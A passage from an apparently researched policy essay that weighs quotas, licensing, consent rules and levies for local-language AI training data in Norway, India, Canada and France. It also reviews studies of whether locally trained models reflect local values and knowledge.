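
The easiest way to avoid that repetition is to translate English text by machine. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens, or an average of 133 billion per language. Adding 133 billion translated tokens to Norway's books and newspapers would cut the number of readings from 19 to between four and five, but more than three-quarters of the unique Norwegian text would then be translated from English.

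Machine translation would also be cheap. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million graphics processor hours to make 21 language versions with their larger translation models, or about 150,000 hours each. At an assumed US$2 an hour, one version would cost about US$300,000, less than a tenth of what Norway's library pays for newspapers each year. Smaller models would cost even less.

Translated text works well as training data, which is awkward for supporters of a quota. Idahl and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of either translated or original web text and compared them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations scored about 15 percent higher on standard tests, and matched the others' final score after 72 percent less training. This may be partly because the translated pages came from a carefully selected English collection. The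 researchers trained each model only once, though the gap is large.

On tests of Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, however, models trained on original text did better in both of Norway's written standards. This makes sense, because an American web page translated into Norwegian is still about American schools, courts and television. In Mímir, translated books also helped less than Norwegian originals, although the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Translation may therefore serve a quota quite well if the purpose is correct and fluent Norwegian, but it mostly defeats the purpose if the aim is knowledge of Norway.

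A developer could also have a language model write new Norwegian text, or rewrite each newspaper article in ten ways. Sedova and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found rephrased web pages a workable alternative to repeating the originals. But the quota would count all ten versions of an article about a council meeting in Bergen, even though they contain no more facts about Bergen than one version does and may contain new errors.

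Duplicating pages is cheaper still, but it works badly. A developer that didn't want to pay publishers could use only the free corpus of Norwegian government documents, which has 2.6 billion tokens. It would have to repeat the corpus 288 times to meet the quota, far past the point where Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition stops helping.

How a developer arranges the copies also matters. Chai and Xiong measured a model's prediction error on new text in bits per byte. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer texts raised the error by only 0.004. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it later, raised the error by as much as 0.46.

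The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Training a small model on the same computer code 16 times did clear damage, while doing the same with books showed none. This is encouraging for a country whose main source of training data is books.

Splitting the words into tokens differently on each reading makes heavy repetition less harmful. In Chai and Xiong's tests, it made the model slightly worse at up to four readings but clearly better at 16. It also produces more tokens from the same text, so it would help a developer meet a quota counted in tokens even if it didn't improve the model.

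A developer could also put the Norwegian text at the point in training where it has the least influence, much as French radio stations move French songs to quieter hours. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures* found that models trained only on English for the first quarter of training, and then on all languages, ended up about as good at the other languages as models trained on all of them from the start. This suggests that moving the Norwegian text toward the end wouldn't reduce its influence much.

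A model might lose a language if all the text in that language came at the beginning of training. Whenever the researchers added new languages, the models temporarily got worse at the ones they already knew. They recovered because those languages stayed in the mixture. If a developer used all its Norwegian text in the first month, nothing later in training would restore the model's Norwegian. Nobody in these studies tested that, but a cautious regulator would require developers to spread local text over all of training, as China's rule on batches may do.

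### Twenty-one countries can't each have 5 percent

Radio and catalogue quotas apply country by country, so Netflix can offer more French films in France without changing what it offers in Italy. A developer usually trains one model for all countries, so every country's quota would apply to the same corpus.

If 21 countries each demanded a separate 5 percent, the total would be 105 percent. The practical limit on the number of quotas is much lower, because developers also need English, computer code and mathematics. Eight such quotas would fill the entire share of the *Apertus* training data that is in languages other than English.

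Lower quotas would be feasible, but one percentage can't suit every country. The Maltese part of Idahl and colleagues' translated corpus is 182 times as large as the biggest comparable collection of original Maltese web text, which implies that the original collection has well under a billion tokens. A 1 percent quota, which would suit Norway, would require a developer to train on that collection about 200 times.

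Neighbouring countries could share a quota. A joint Scandinavian requirement would take up less of the corpus than three separate ones, and training on each language would improve the model's performance in the others. But a developer could fill the whole share with Swedish, which has more speakers than Norwegian or Danish.

Another solution is to apply the quota to a national version of a model. The developer would train one general model and then continue training a copy with extra Norwegian. Longpre and colleagues found that this approach usually works better for a language with limited text. In their tests, starting from a multilingual model gave better results with fewer than 144 billion training tokens, while starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. If the extra training came to 200 billion tokens, Norway could require 40 percent Norwegian, and the developer would use the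 books, newspapers and web pages only once or twice.

The developer would then have to maintain a separate version for each country, which is expensive for a small market. Some companies might not offer their models in Norway at all. The requirement would also not cover the general model's training data, which would still supply most of the Norwegian version's information.

### Testing the model instead

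A government could avoid most of these problems by setting a minimum score on tests of the local language and knowledge. Norway could test Norwegian while Malta tested Maltese, and one model could pass both. The regulator would need only the finished model, as with China's tests of what models generate, and the developer could use whatever data and methods worked best.

Norway already has suitable material in NorEval, the public set of tests that de la Rosa and colleagues used. If Norway required a score of 50 out of 100 for Norwegian language, the Mímir model trained from scratch on the larger corpus, with all the protected books and newspapers, would fail with 47.6. The model trained on the smaller corpus scored 38.3, but after fine-tuning on about 5,000 instructions it would pass with 53.5.

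Supporters of a test could reasonably say the second developer found a much cheaper way to get good results. But some of the gain may come only from practice with the question format, and the score alone can't show how much of it someone writing a letter would notice.

The main weakness of this approach is that developers could train to the test. Anyone can download the NorEval questions, so a developer could train its model on them, or on thousands of similar ones it had written. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but to test most commercial models it would have to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them, so the regulator would need new questions every year.

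It would also have to choose the kind of question carefully. Idahl and colleagues found that standard multiple-choice tests couldn't distinguish between models trained on better and worse translations, although a language model that judged their writing for fluency could. Models trained on translated text sometimes scored higher on Norwegian versions of tests first written in English. A minimum score on such tests would encourage developers to use more translated American web pages. Questions written in Norway, with people judging at least some of the answers, would be a better guide, but they would cost more and the results would be easier to dispute.

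Writers and publishers could also earn more from a quota than from a test. A quota forces developers to find a large amount of Norwegian text. Publishers control much of the best of it, so they could charge a high price. A developer that can pass a test with translated pages and a few thousand instructions has little reason to pay them.

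## Paying for training data in India, Canada and Europe

Governments can make developers pay for text without setting a quota. An Indian government committee has proposed a compulsory licence, a Canadian parliamentary committee wants developers to get permission first, and the French AI company Mistral has proposed a levy to fund new cultural works. These plans are mostly about fairness to creators, but each could also change how much local work developers train on.

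### India's single licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published its committee's working paper, "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", on 8 December 2025. Under the proposal, AI developers would have the right to train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, but would owe royalties to the owners, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

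LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that, under the proposal from India's DPIIT committee, publishers would be unable to opt out of AI training on content freely available online. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that the committee had rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted.

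The royalty would be a share of the developer's global revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and courts could review it, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). Developers would start paying once they commercialised a model, but they would also owe royalties for past training. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* calls the proposed collecting body CRCAT. The non-profit would collect for all owners, including those who aren't members. This matters because most people who write online don't belong to a copyright society.

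The total is easy to calculate:

*royalty = rate × global revenue*

Suppose a developer earns US$10 billion a year worldwide and the rate is 1 percent. It owes $100 million. If CRCAT keeps a tenth for its costs, $90 million is left to divide. Suppose also that the developer trained on 3 trillion tokens of protected text, 2 percent of it Indian, and that CRCAT pays by length. The result depends mostly on who may claim:

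| Who shares the money | Novel of 100,000 tokens | Newspaper archive of 1 billion tokens | All Indian owners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of all the protected text | $3 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Indian owners only | $150 | $1.5 million | $90 million |

Indian writers would get 50 times as much under the second rule. But copyright treaties generally require a country to treat foreign authors like its own, so India would have trouble adopting that rule. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rights holders, objects similarly to a possible Australian fund for Australian creators, saying it would break a trade agreement with the United States.

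CRCAT could instead pay the same amount for every work. That would be simpler but would reward people for registering as many works as possible. If 20 million works shared the $90 million, each would earn $4.50, and someone who registered 10,000 machine-written e-books would collect about $45,000. To prevent this, India would have to decide whether such books can have copyright. The committee's second paper is about that question, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*.

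A royalty based on revenue helps local work because a developer that has paid it can train on another Hindi novel without owing more royalties. If the developer had to pay for each work separately, it would leave out every work that seemed worth less than its price. The licence removes a legal obstacle to using Indian text, but it gives developers no reason to look for that text.

Basing the royalty on global revenue would also cause trouble if other countries did the same, because twenty countries charging 1 percent each would take a fifth of a developer's revenue. A royalty on the revenue earned in each country would avoid this, but it would raise much less for a country where most people use the free version.

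### Opposition and delay in India

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the committee's proposal, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). In February 2026 Nasscom argued that India hadn't studied the existing market for training data, and that a law might displace deals "that are quietly working". The Digital Creators Coalition quotes this passage with approval. The two sides agree here even though many technology companies would prefer to pay nothing and rights holders want to keep the power to refuse.

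Waiting for the market to develop is a reasonable suggestion if the aim is to find a fair price. It does less for people who are unlikely to be offered a deal. A large newspaper can negotiate with OpenAI, but a freelance writer who publishes in Marathi probably can't.

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court made the licence harder to defend. The news agency ANI had asked for an interim order against OpenAI for training on its articles. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal refused, taking the provisional view that the training fell within an existing copyright exception. The judge said that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources.

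A single national licence would answer that objection, since its main purpose is to avoid many separate negotiations. But the ruling weakens the owners' position in the meantime, because if developers can already train for free, they have little reason to accept a royalty unless Parliament imposes one.

Parliament doesn't seem close to doing so. In December 2025 an official expected changes to copyright law within three years. The public could comment on the paper until 6 February 2026. Hindustan Times reported in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) that by October the committee had fallen silent and its second paper was months late. The Digital Creators Coalition wrote in November that India had not moved forward with the licence, after the American government, creators and technology companies opposed it.

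### Canada's proposal to require consent

In Canada, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, recommends "a clear opt-in consent requirement" for training on copyrighted works. Developers would need permission before using a work, and owners could refuse. Developers would also have to disclose where their training data came from. The government doesn't have to follow these recommendations.

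The law professor Michael Geist thinks the consent rule would leave models with less Canadian work. In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data* (Geist, 2025), he told the committee that minimum-content requirements and rules on promoting Canadian work "simply do not map onto AI" and could backfire if developers responded by leaving Canadian material out. He would prefer more openness about datasets, cheaper access to Canadian material and public AI systems that encourage its use.

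After the committee reported, Geist applied the same reasoning to consent in *AI Without Canada*. A model is only as representative as its training data. Canadian work is a small fraction of the world's training data, so a developer loses little by leaving it out, and asking every owner for permission is expensive. Geist points out that other places are less strict. The European Union allows training unless the owner objects, and Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that cover AI.

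Geist's main evidence comes from Canada's Online News Act, which aimed to make large platforms pay for links to news. Meta responded by blocking news in Canada entirely, and users of its services then saw fewer conventional news sources and more substitutes.

Google, by contrast, agreed to pay under the same law. Rudyard Griffiths, publisher of *The Hub*, calls the law a "cautionary tale", partly because publishers who want a share of Google's money must make all their content available for scraping, including paywalled articles. The other company's removal of Canadian news shows that a developer might drop local work instead of paying for it, but not that most would.

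The comparison also has a legal weakness. Meta could escape the news law by blocking news, but a consent rule would protect foreign works as well as Canadian ones, so a developer training a model in Toronto couldn't avoid it by leaving out only Canadian books. A country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its borders, so a company that trained its model in Virginia could keep using Canadian books if American law allowed it.

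More likely, developers would train their models elsewhere, as Geist also predicted. Foreign models might then keep most of their Canadian material, though cautious companies could still drop some publishers to avoid lawsuits. Canadian developers who stayed would have less text of every kind to train on, which would conflict with the committee's other goal of having AI tools trained on representative Canadian culture.

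Geist's argument works less well against quotas. A quota forces developers to include local work, and they can avoid the quota only by not offering their models in the country. The objections in the Norwegian example are stronger reasons to think quotas suit AI poorly: there isn't enough text, and many countries can't each claim a share of one corpus.

### The case for asking first

Canada's cultural organisations reply that developers have a reason to negotiate when owners can refuse the use of their work. In the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions' *For a Sovereign AI in Canada*, a group of more than 50 organisations sets out three principles: authorisation, remuneration and transparency. Owners can use developers' disclosures to identify which ones to approach for payment.

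The music industry is the most encouraging precedent. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada told the committee that the industry survived the file-sharing service Napster because record companies held out for payment, and licensed streaming followed. Jonathan Roberge, a Quebec researcher, objected that streaming hadn't earned artists enough to live on. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada added that AI relies less and less on human work. If that is right, demand for copyrighted work may keep falling while its owners hold out for payment.

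The coalition also wants the government to support Canadian AI companies only if they get permission and pay for any protected works they use. Like Canada's film certification, this would give subsidised companies a reason to negotiate with Canadian owners, but they could also comply by licensing American works or using only free text.

Some owners want the right to consent so that they can keep their work out of AI models. The Indigenous Screen Office wants a ban on using AI to gather or generate material about Indigenous ceremonies and traditions. Rezolution Pictures, a Montreal company, couldn't find culturally appropriate images for its documentary *Red Fever* in image libraries or with existing AI systems, so it built a small dataset with the consent of the artists involved. A quota that counted Indigenous material would encourage developers to collect works that some communities want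 to control.

The committee acknowledges that putting more Canadian work into models conflicts with keeping control of it. It also recommends Canadian-owned public data infrastructure and cultural data trusts, in which communities would set the terms of access. These could bring some work back into training, but only as much as the owners agreed to share.

### Licensing deals and opt-outs

Developers do pay for some protected work. The committee notes that in November 2025 Universal, Sony and Warner licensed their music catalogues to the AI company Klay, and that Warner also reached agreements with Udio, Stability AI and Suno. These deals are good evidence that developers can get consent and pay for large catalogues. They provide little evidence about local work, because the committee doesn't report how much of the licensed music is Canadian.

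Small owners are at a disadvantage because negotiating a contract costs about the same however many works it covers. Legal work costing $2,000 would come to a fifth of a cent per song for a catalogue of a million songs, but $40 per book for a press with 50 titles. In the Indian example, a novel earned $3 when owners everywhere shared the money, so a developer that had to negotiate every contract would probably skip the small press.

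Collective licences reduce this cost. Norway's national library pays newspapers under one agreement, and British organisations are working on a scheme in which AI developers would pay through a collective body (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*).

Australia has been considering something closer to a quota. In October 2026 the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders wrote to the prime minister about press reports that developers might get legal protection if they paid into a fund or made a set number of licensing deals. The Digital Creators Coalition calls the second option "licensing quotas". The Alliance and the Coalition both oppose the plans, and there was no draft law by early November.

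A minimum number of deals would be much easier to check than a share of tokens. But a developer could meet it by signing the cheapest contracts available and then hardly using the works. If the law required 50 deals, 50 small newsletters could count as much as 50 national newspapers.

The European Union has more experience with the opposite rule, which lets developers train on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights, for example in a machine-readable file on a website. Geist thinks a well-designed opt-out can offer creators a real choice. Most of the Canadian committee's witnesses disagreed. Music Canada pointed out that musicians' work appears on many platforms they don't control, where they can't put up such a file. Arezki Raab of Copibec, a Quebec copyright society, said the programs that collect web pages regularly ignore these files or never check them.

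The complaints about opt-outs are plausible, but they are testimony, and nobody outside the AI companies can tell how common the problem is. Kochetkov explains that owners have no independent way to inspect a training corpus, so their only routine source of information is the summary that EU law requires developers to publish. The summary doesn't have to list individual works.

The default could matter more for local work than the details of either system. Suppose every owner has the same amount of text, and only one in ten ever objects or agrees to its use in AI training. Under an opt-out rule, 90 percent of the text stays available even if all of those owners object, while under a consent rule only 10 percent becomes available even if they all agree. The real difference would be smaller because large publishers and copyright societies can act for thousands of authors at once. It would probably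 remain large for personal websites and small local publications, whose owners are the least likely to act.

### France's presumption that developers used a work

French senators want to help owners prove that a developer used their work. An owner who sues must now show this without seeing the training data. Under a bill described in the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), a civil court would presume that a model had used a protected work if there were signs that it had, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

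A model could trigger the presumption by reproducing passages from a book or by writing in the style of its author. If a novelist shows that a model can imitate her closely, the developer would have to show that it never trained the model on her novels. This is easier than proving that a corpus contains no foreign text, because the developer can search its records for particular titles and sentences. But the search might turn up reviews that quote her at length, and the model may have learned her style from those.

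The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on draft laws, found no constitutional obstacle to the bill in March 2026, subject to some adjustments. In April the Senate's culture committee unanimously approved an amended version that covers companies offering AI systems as well as those that build the underlying models. It would also apply to cases already before the courts.

The senators hope the threat of losing in court will persuade developers to keep good records and sign licences. It is hard to predict how this would affect the amount of French text in training data. A developer could license more French books, or it could remove French authors whose style is easy to recognise. Removing them might not help unless the developer's records were complete enough to convince a judge that it hadn't used their work.

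The European Parliament backed a similar approach in March 2026, when it adopted a resolution based on a report by the German member Axel Voss. The resolution mentions a presumption of use and calls for more transparency about training data, fair payment and better ways for owners to control the use of their work. It isn't a law, and its demands would be hard to enforce against companies that train their models outside Europe.

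Barring non-compliant models from the European market would solve that problem, because a company that trained its model in the United States would still have to meet the conditions to sell it there. The EU is a much larger market than Canada, so a company would lose more by leaving. Still, a developer could comply by deleting protected works instead of licensing them. It would have to delete unlicensed American novels as well as French ones, since European copyright protects both. The amount of European work in the training data would then fall, but its share might hardly change.

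### Levies that pay for new work

Mistral's proposal would raise money from AI companies and put it into a fund for new cultural works. If the French senators' bill fails to bring about fair payment, the senators would tax the revenue that AI companies earn in France to compensate the cultural sector for its losses.

A levy removes the need to determine which works a model used. A company pays the same amount however much French text its corpus contains, so it has no reason to add or remove local work. Levies also favour companies with little revenue, including new European ones, over larger rivals.

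The fund could still increase the supply of local text, but not by much. If a levy raised $100 million a year and the fund spent all of it on books, at the roughly $25,000 a title that Norway pays for adult prose, it could pay for 4,000 books a year. At 100,000 tokens each, they would contain 400 million tokens, or less than 0.003 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Developers would also need permission to train on the books, unless the fund made that permission a condition of its grants.

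Investment obligations for broadcasters and streaming services have the same basic weakness, because paying for a local series doesn't make anyone watch it. But a streaming service that finances a French drama can show it to subscribers, so it has a reason to choose one they might like and to promote it. An AI company that pays a levy gets no comparable benefit from a French novel and may never learn that the novel exists.

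A government could bring the two closer by letting developers spend the money on local text for their own models. A company that earned $50 million a year in Norway and had to invest 10 percent would spend $5 million a year, slightly more than the national library pays for newspapers. It would then have some reason to train on the text it bought. But it could also commission cheap text and leave it unused.

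## Whether models trained for a country reflect its culture

Quotas, payments and public digitisation can all put more local text into a model's training data. Governments hope the model will then answer more like a local person. This could mean that it writes the local language fluently, gets local facts right, expresses local values or writes in a local style. More local text clearly helps with language and facts, but there is much less evidence that it changes a model's values or style.

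### Indian values and American answers

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for India with six global ones. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra, each with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o and five open models, several of which the Indian developers had built on.

The first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in about 120 countries. The topics include happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). The answers place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

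Agarwal and colleagues asked each model the ten questions 100 times each and placed the models on the same map. None landed in India's quarter of it. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, every Indian model was farther from India than the average American was. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the American average, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, was closer still.

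The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers were to those of each country's respondents, from 0 to 1, and then calculated which way the model leaned:

*lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)*

A lean of 1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, and no model leaned significantly toward India under the standard prompt. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In the survey, 53 percent of Indians called it very or somewhat good, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M assigned a 98 percent probability to "very bad".

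The scores behind this test are kinder to the Indian models than the lean is. Americans' answers had an average similarity of 0.48 to Indians' answers, and four of the six Indian models scored higher than that. So the finding about the average American holds for the map but not for the opinion questions. The four models with a known foreign parent in the study also came closer to Indian opinion than that parent:

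| Foreign model → Indian model | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |

The models moved closer to Americans as well as Indians, probably because they spread their answers more evenly over the options rather than because they picked up Indian opinions. When a country's public is divided, an even spread is closer to people's answers than 99 percent on one option.

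Local text may be a poor source of local values. Surveys are designed to represent all adults, but the people who write newspapers and books are probably more educated and more urban than average. An Indian newspaper archive is unlikely to contain many articles in favour of military rule, even if many Indians tell pollsters they like the idea. It's also not obvious that a government should want a model to repeat that opinion.

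A model can describe a country's values without expressing them by default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on the same ten survey questions for 40 countries. The models estimate countries' values fairly well but are less reliable about how those values have changed. A user who wants to know what Indians think may therefore get a reasonable answer by asking a foreign model directly.

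### Facts and etiquette

Agarwal and colleagues also gave the models 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture and 20 about American culture. One of the Indian questions was which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). All 12 models did better on the American questions. This doesn't prove much by itself, because the American questions may have been easier.

Comparing each Indian model with its foreign parent avoids that problem. On the Indian questions, Gajendra scored 45 percent and Airavata 52 percent, while their parent, Llama 2, scored 57 percent. Sarvam-M scored 79 percent, down from its parent's 81, and only Aryabhatta improved, from 50 to 53 percent. Changes of two or three points mean little here, since one question out of 46 is worth about two points, but none of the models showed a large gain.

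The last benchmark described social situations and asked whether someone had behaved acceptably. In one, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand at a dinner in India, which many Indians would find disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 got this right and Sarvam-M got it wrong. Across all 29 Indian situations, accuracy fell from 61 percent for Mistral 3.1 to 35 percent for Sarvam-M, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

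Some of that drop probably comes from damage the extra training did to a more general skill. When the question stated the rule, for example that people in this culture avoid eating with the left hand, Sarvam-M still scored 14 points lower than Mistral 3.1, even though a model doesn't need to know Indian manners to apply a rule it has just been given.

### What the Indian study can't show

Developers built at least five of the six Indian models by further training finished foreign models. For Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, they relied on instructions machine-translated from English, which can teach a model Hindi but little about India.

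The study is therefore good evidence that adding translated text late in training doesn't make a model culturally Indian. It is much weaker evidence about a law requiring a share of Indian text in pretraining. Krutrim-2 may be the one model relevant to such a law, because an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, and it still leaned toward American opinion. But it is only one model, and the study doesn't establish how much of its pretraining text was Indian. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main problem is the shortage of local text in pretraining, which a training-data requirement would try to change.

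### Home-grown models in six countries

A wider comparison includes several models that companies pretrained themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They used 787 multiple-choice questions, mostly about society, history and geography, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares the home-grown models with a foreign model in the same size class and with GPT-4o (scores are percentages):

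| Questions | Home-grown model | Score | Foreign model | Score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85 | Mistral-123B | 68 | 82 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72 | Mistral-123B | 57 | 88 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95 | Qwen2-72B | 90 | 98 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 46 | Llama 3 8B | 47 | 73 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 61 | Llama 3 8B | 62 | 95 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its own country's questions. Chae and colleagues reasonably conclude that a home-grown model isn't automatically better at local culture. But the large Chinese, Korean and French models did beat the foreign model next to them in the table. The Thai and Nordic models, which are further-trained versions of Llama 3, did no better than Llama 3 itself. (The Nordic model is Swedish, so Norway had no model of its own in the comparison.)

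In a supplementary test, the Korean model Exaone 3.5 (32 billion parameters) scored 75 percent on the Korean questions, and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) scored 73 percent. Exaone was 17 to 26 points behind Llama on the Chinese, Thai and Norwegian questions, so its Korean score seems to come from a deliberate focus on Korean. It's hard to say how much Korean text this took, because most of these developers don't disclose their training data.

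Native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5. For cultural fit in answers to practical questions, the Norwegian raters gave GPT-4o a 5.0 and the Nordic model a 1.8. The Korean raters preferred GPT-4o on these questions, by 4.8 to 4.3, but preferred HyperClovaX when the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, by 4.7 to 4.3. There were just 15 raters, two or three for each country, so only very large gaps like the Norwegian one mean much.

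Chae and colleagues also tested the models' safety with adversarial prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The Thai and Nordic models gave such answers considerably more often than Llama 3 did. Extra training for a local market can apparently weaken the safeguards in the original model.

### More local text, more local facts

The best evidence in favour of local text comes from Japan. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) evaluated 35 models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. They roughly estimated how much computing was used to train each model in each language by multiplying its number of parameters by its training tokens in that language.

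Knowledge about Japan and skill at translating English into Japanese rose together, forming an ability separate from everything else. This ability correlated at 0.78 with the computing used for Japanese text, but only 0.16 with the computing used for English. On one test of Japanese knowledge, the models with the most of this ability scored about 40 points higher than those with the least.

In school subjects, arithmetic and programming, however, models that did well in English also did well in Japanese, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. A quota for Japanese text would therefore give a Japanese student little extra help with algebra, though it may help a lot with questions about a minor shogun.

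The study compares existing models, so it can't rule out that companies that bought more Japanese text also did other things better. The models are also old. But the result has a simple explanation. English pages rarely mention minor shoguns, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that whether a model recalls a fact depends largely on how often the fact appears in its pretraining text.

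Some of the Japanese models, like most of the Indian ones, began as English models. Developers then trained these Japanese models on another 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese text. Norway's books, newspapers and web pages total roughly 60 to 80 billion tokens, which is within that range. Local text can therefore help even when it is added after the initial training, provided there is enough of it and it is about the country. The gain also depends on the test, since Norway's Mímir project found that a larger corpus barely improved world knowledge.

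A small comparison in French found a similar result. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 84 questions about French culture. CroissantLLM, a small French-focused model, got 11 right, while a general-purpose Alibaba model of the same size got three. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trend rather than a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in more than their training text.

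### Telling fluency from knowledge

A model that fails a question in Greek may not have the fact, or it may have the fact and handle Greek badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these two problems for about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked both general and local questions, each in English and in the local language, and calculated:

*local-knowledge advantage = (local-language score − English score on local questions) − (local-language score − English score on general questions)*

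The second bracket measures how much worse the model is in the local language generally. Subtracting it leaves the extra benefit of asking about a country in its own language. Suppose a model scores 5 points lower in Greek than in English on Greek history, but 15 points lower in Greek on general questions. Its local-knowledge advantage is 10 points, even though English still gives better answers about Greek history. (The real calculation also adjusts for how hard the questions are.)

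This advantage was positive in 98 percent of model-language pairs. It was larger for Chinese models in Chinese, Emirati models in Arabic and French models in French than for other models in those languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have often learned local facts that don't show in their answers because they handle the language poorly.

Five of the tested models had been adapted by developers to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five had a smaller gap between English and the local language on general questions than ordinary models. The local-knowledge advantage was larger than usual for the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Extra training in a language therefore seems to improve fluency more reliably than knowledge. However, the method compares each model with itself in two languages, so it can't show whether an adapted model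 holds more facts in total.

Better fluency in Igbo, a Nigerian language, wouldn't be enough on its own for models to reflect Igbo culture. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) found in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that most models lacked knowledge of the culture even when asked in English, and that switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse.

### How recent models do on local facts

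Leading commercial models have improved a great deal, but they still do worse on facts found mainly in local sources. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. They distinguished well-documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mostly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional cooking. These are some of the scores in the original languages, where guessing would give 25 percent:

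| Model | Well-documented facts | Facts from local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 45.1 | 32.2 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 easily beat *Apertus*, even though 40 percent of the text used to train *Apertus* was not in English. The result is evidence that a high share of such text is not enough. The test's format may partly explain the result, because a model scored only if it produced the letter of the right answer. The small version of *Apertus* did about as well as one almost nine times its size, which suggests that something other than missing knowledge held both back.

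Chen and colleagues used a harder test, with 1,064 open questions in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every language and scored 68.7 out of 100 overall. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 overall and ByteDance's best Doubao model scored 44.3, but Doubao did better than GPT-5.5 on the Chinese questions, with 55.7 to 44.5. That result fits the idea that home-grown models gain from local text, although ByteDance researchers helped write the test.

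Google's lead shows that a developer doesn't have to be local to do well on local facts. Google may have more text from these countries than anyone else. English text probably doesn't explain its lead, since Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

In the same study, web search added only 4 to 5 points for two models and nothing for a third, so it does not make local training text unnecessary. Local facts are often on sites that search engines index badly, or not online at all. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. Some had found gaps that they could not fill by rewording their prompts, because nobody had digitised the knowledge they needed.

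The need for more local text is greatest in places where it is likely to be scarcest. The models that Romanou and colleagues tested did no better as a group than guessing on 13.6 percent of region-specific questions, whether in English or in the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. Paying people to record and digitise more text there would probably help much more than a quota.

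### What happens to people's writing

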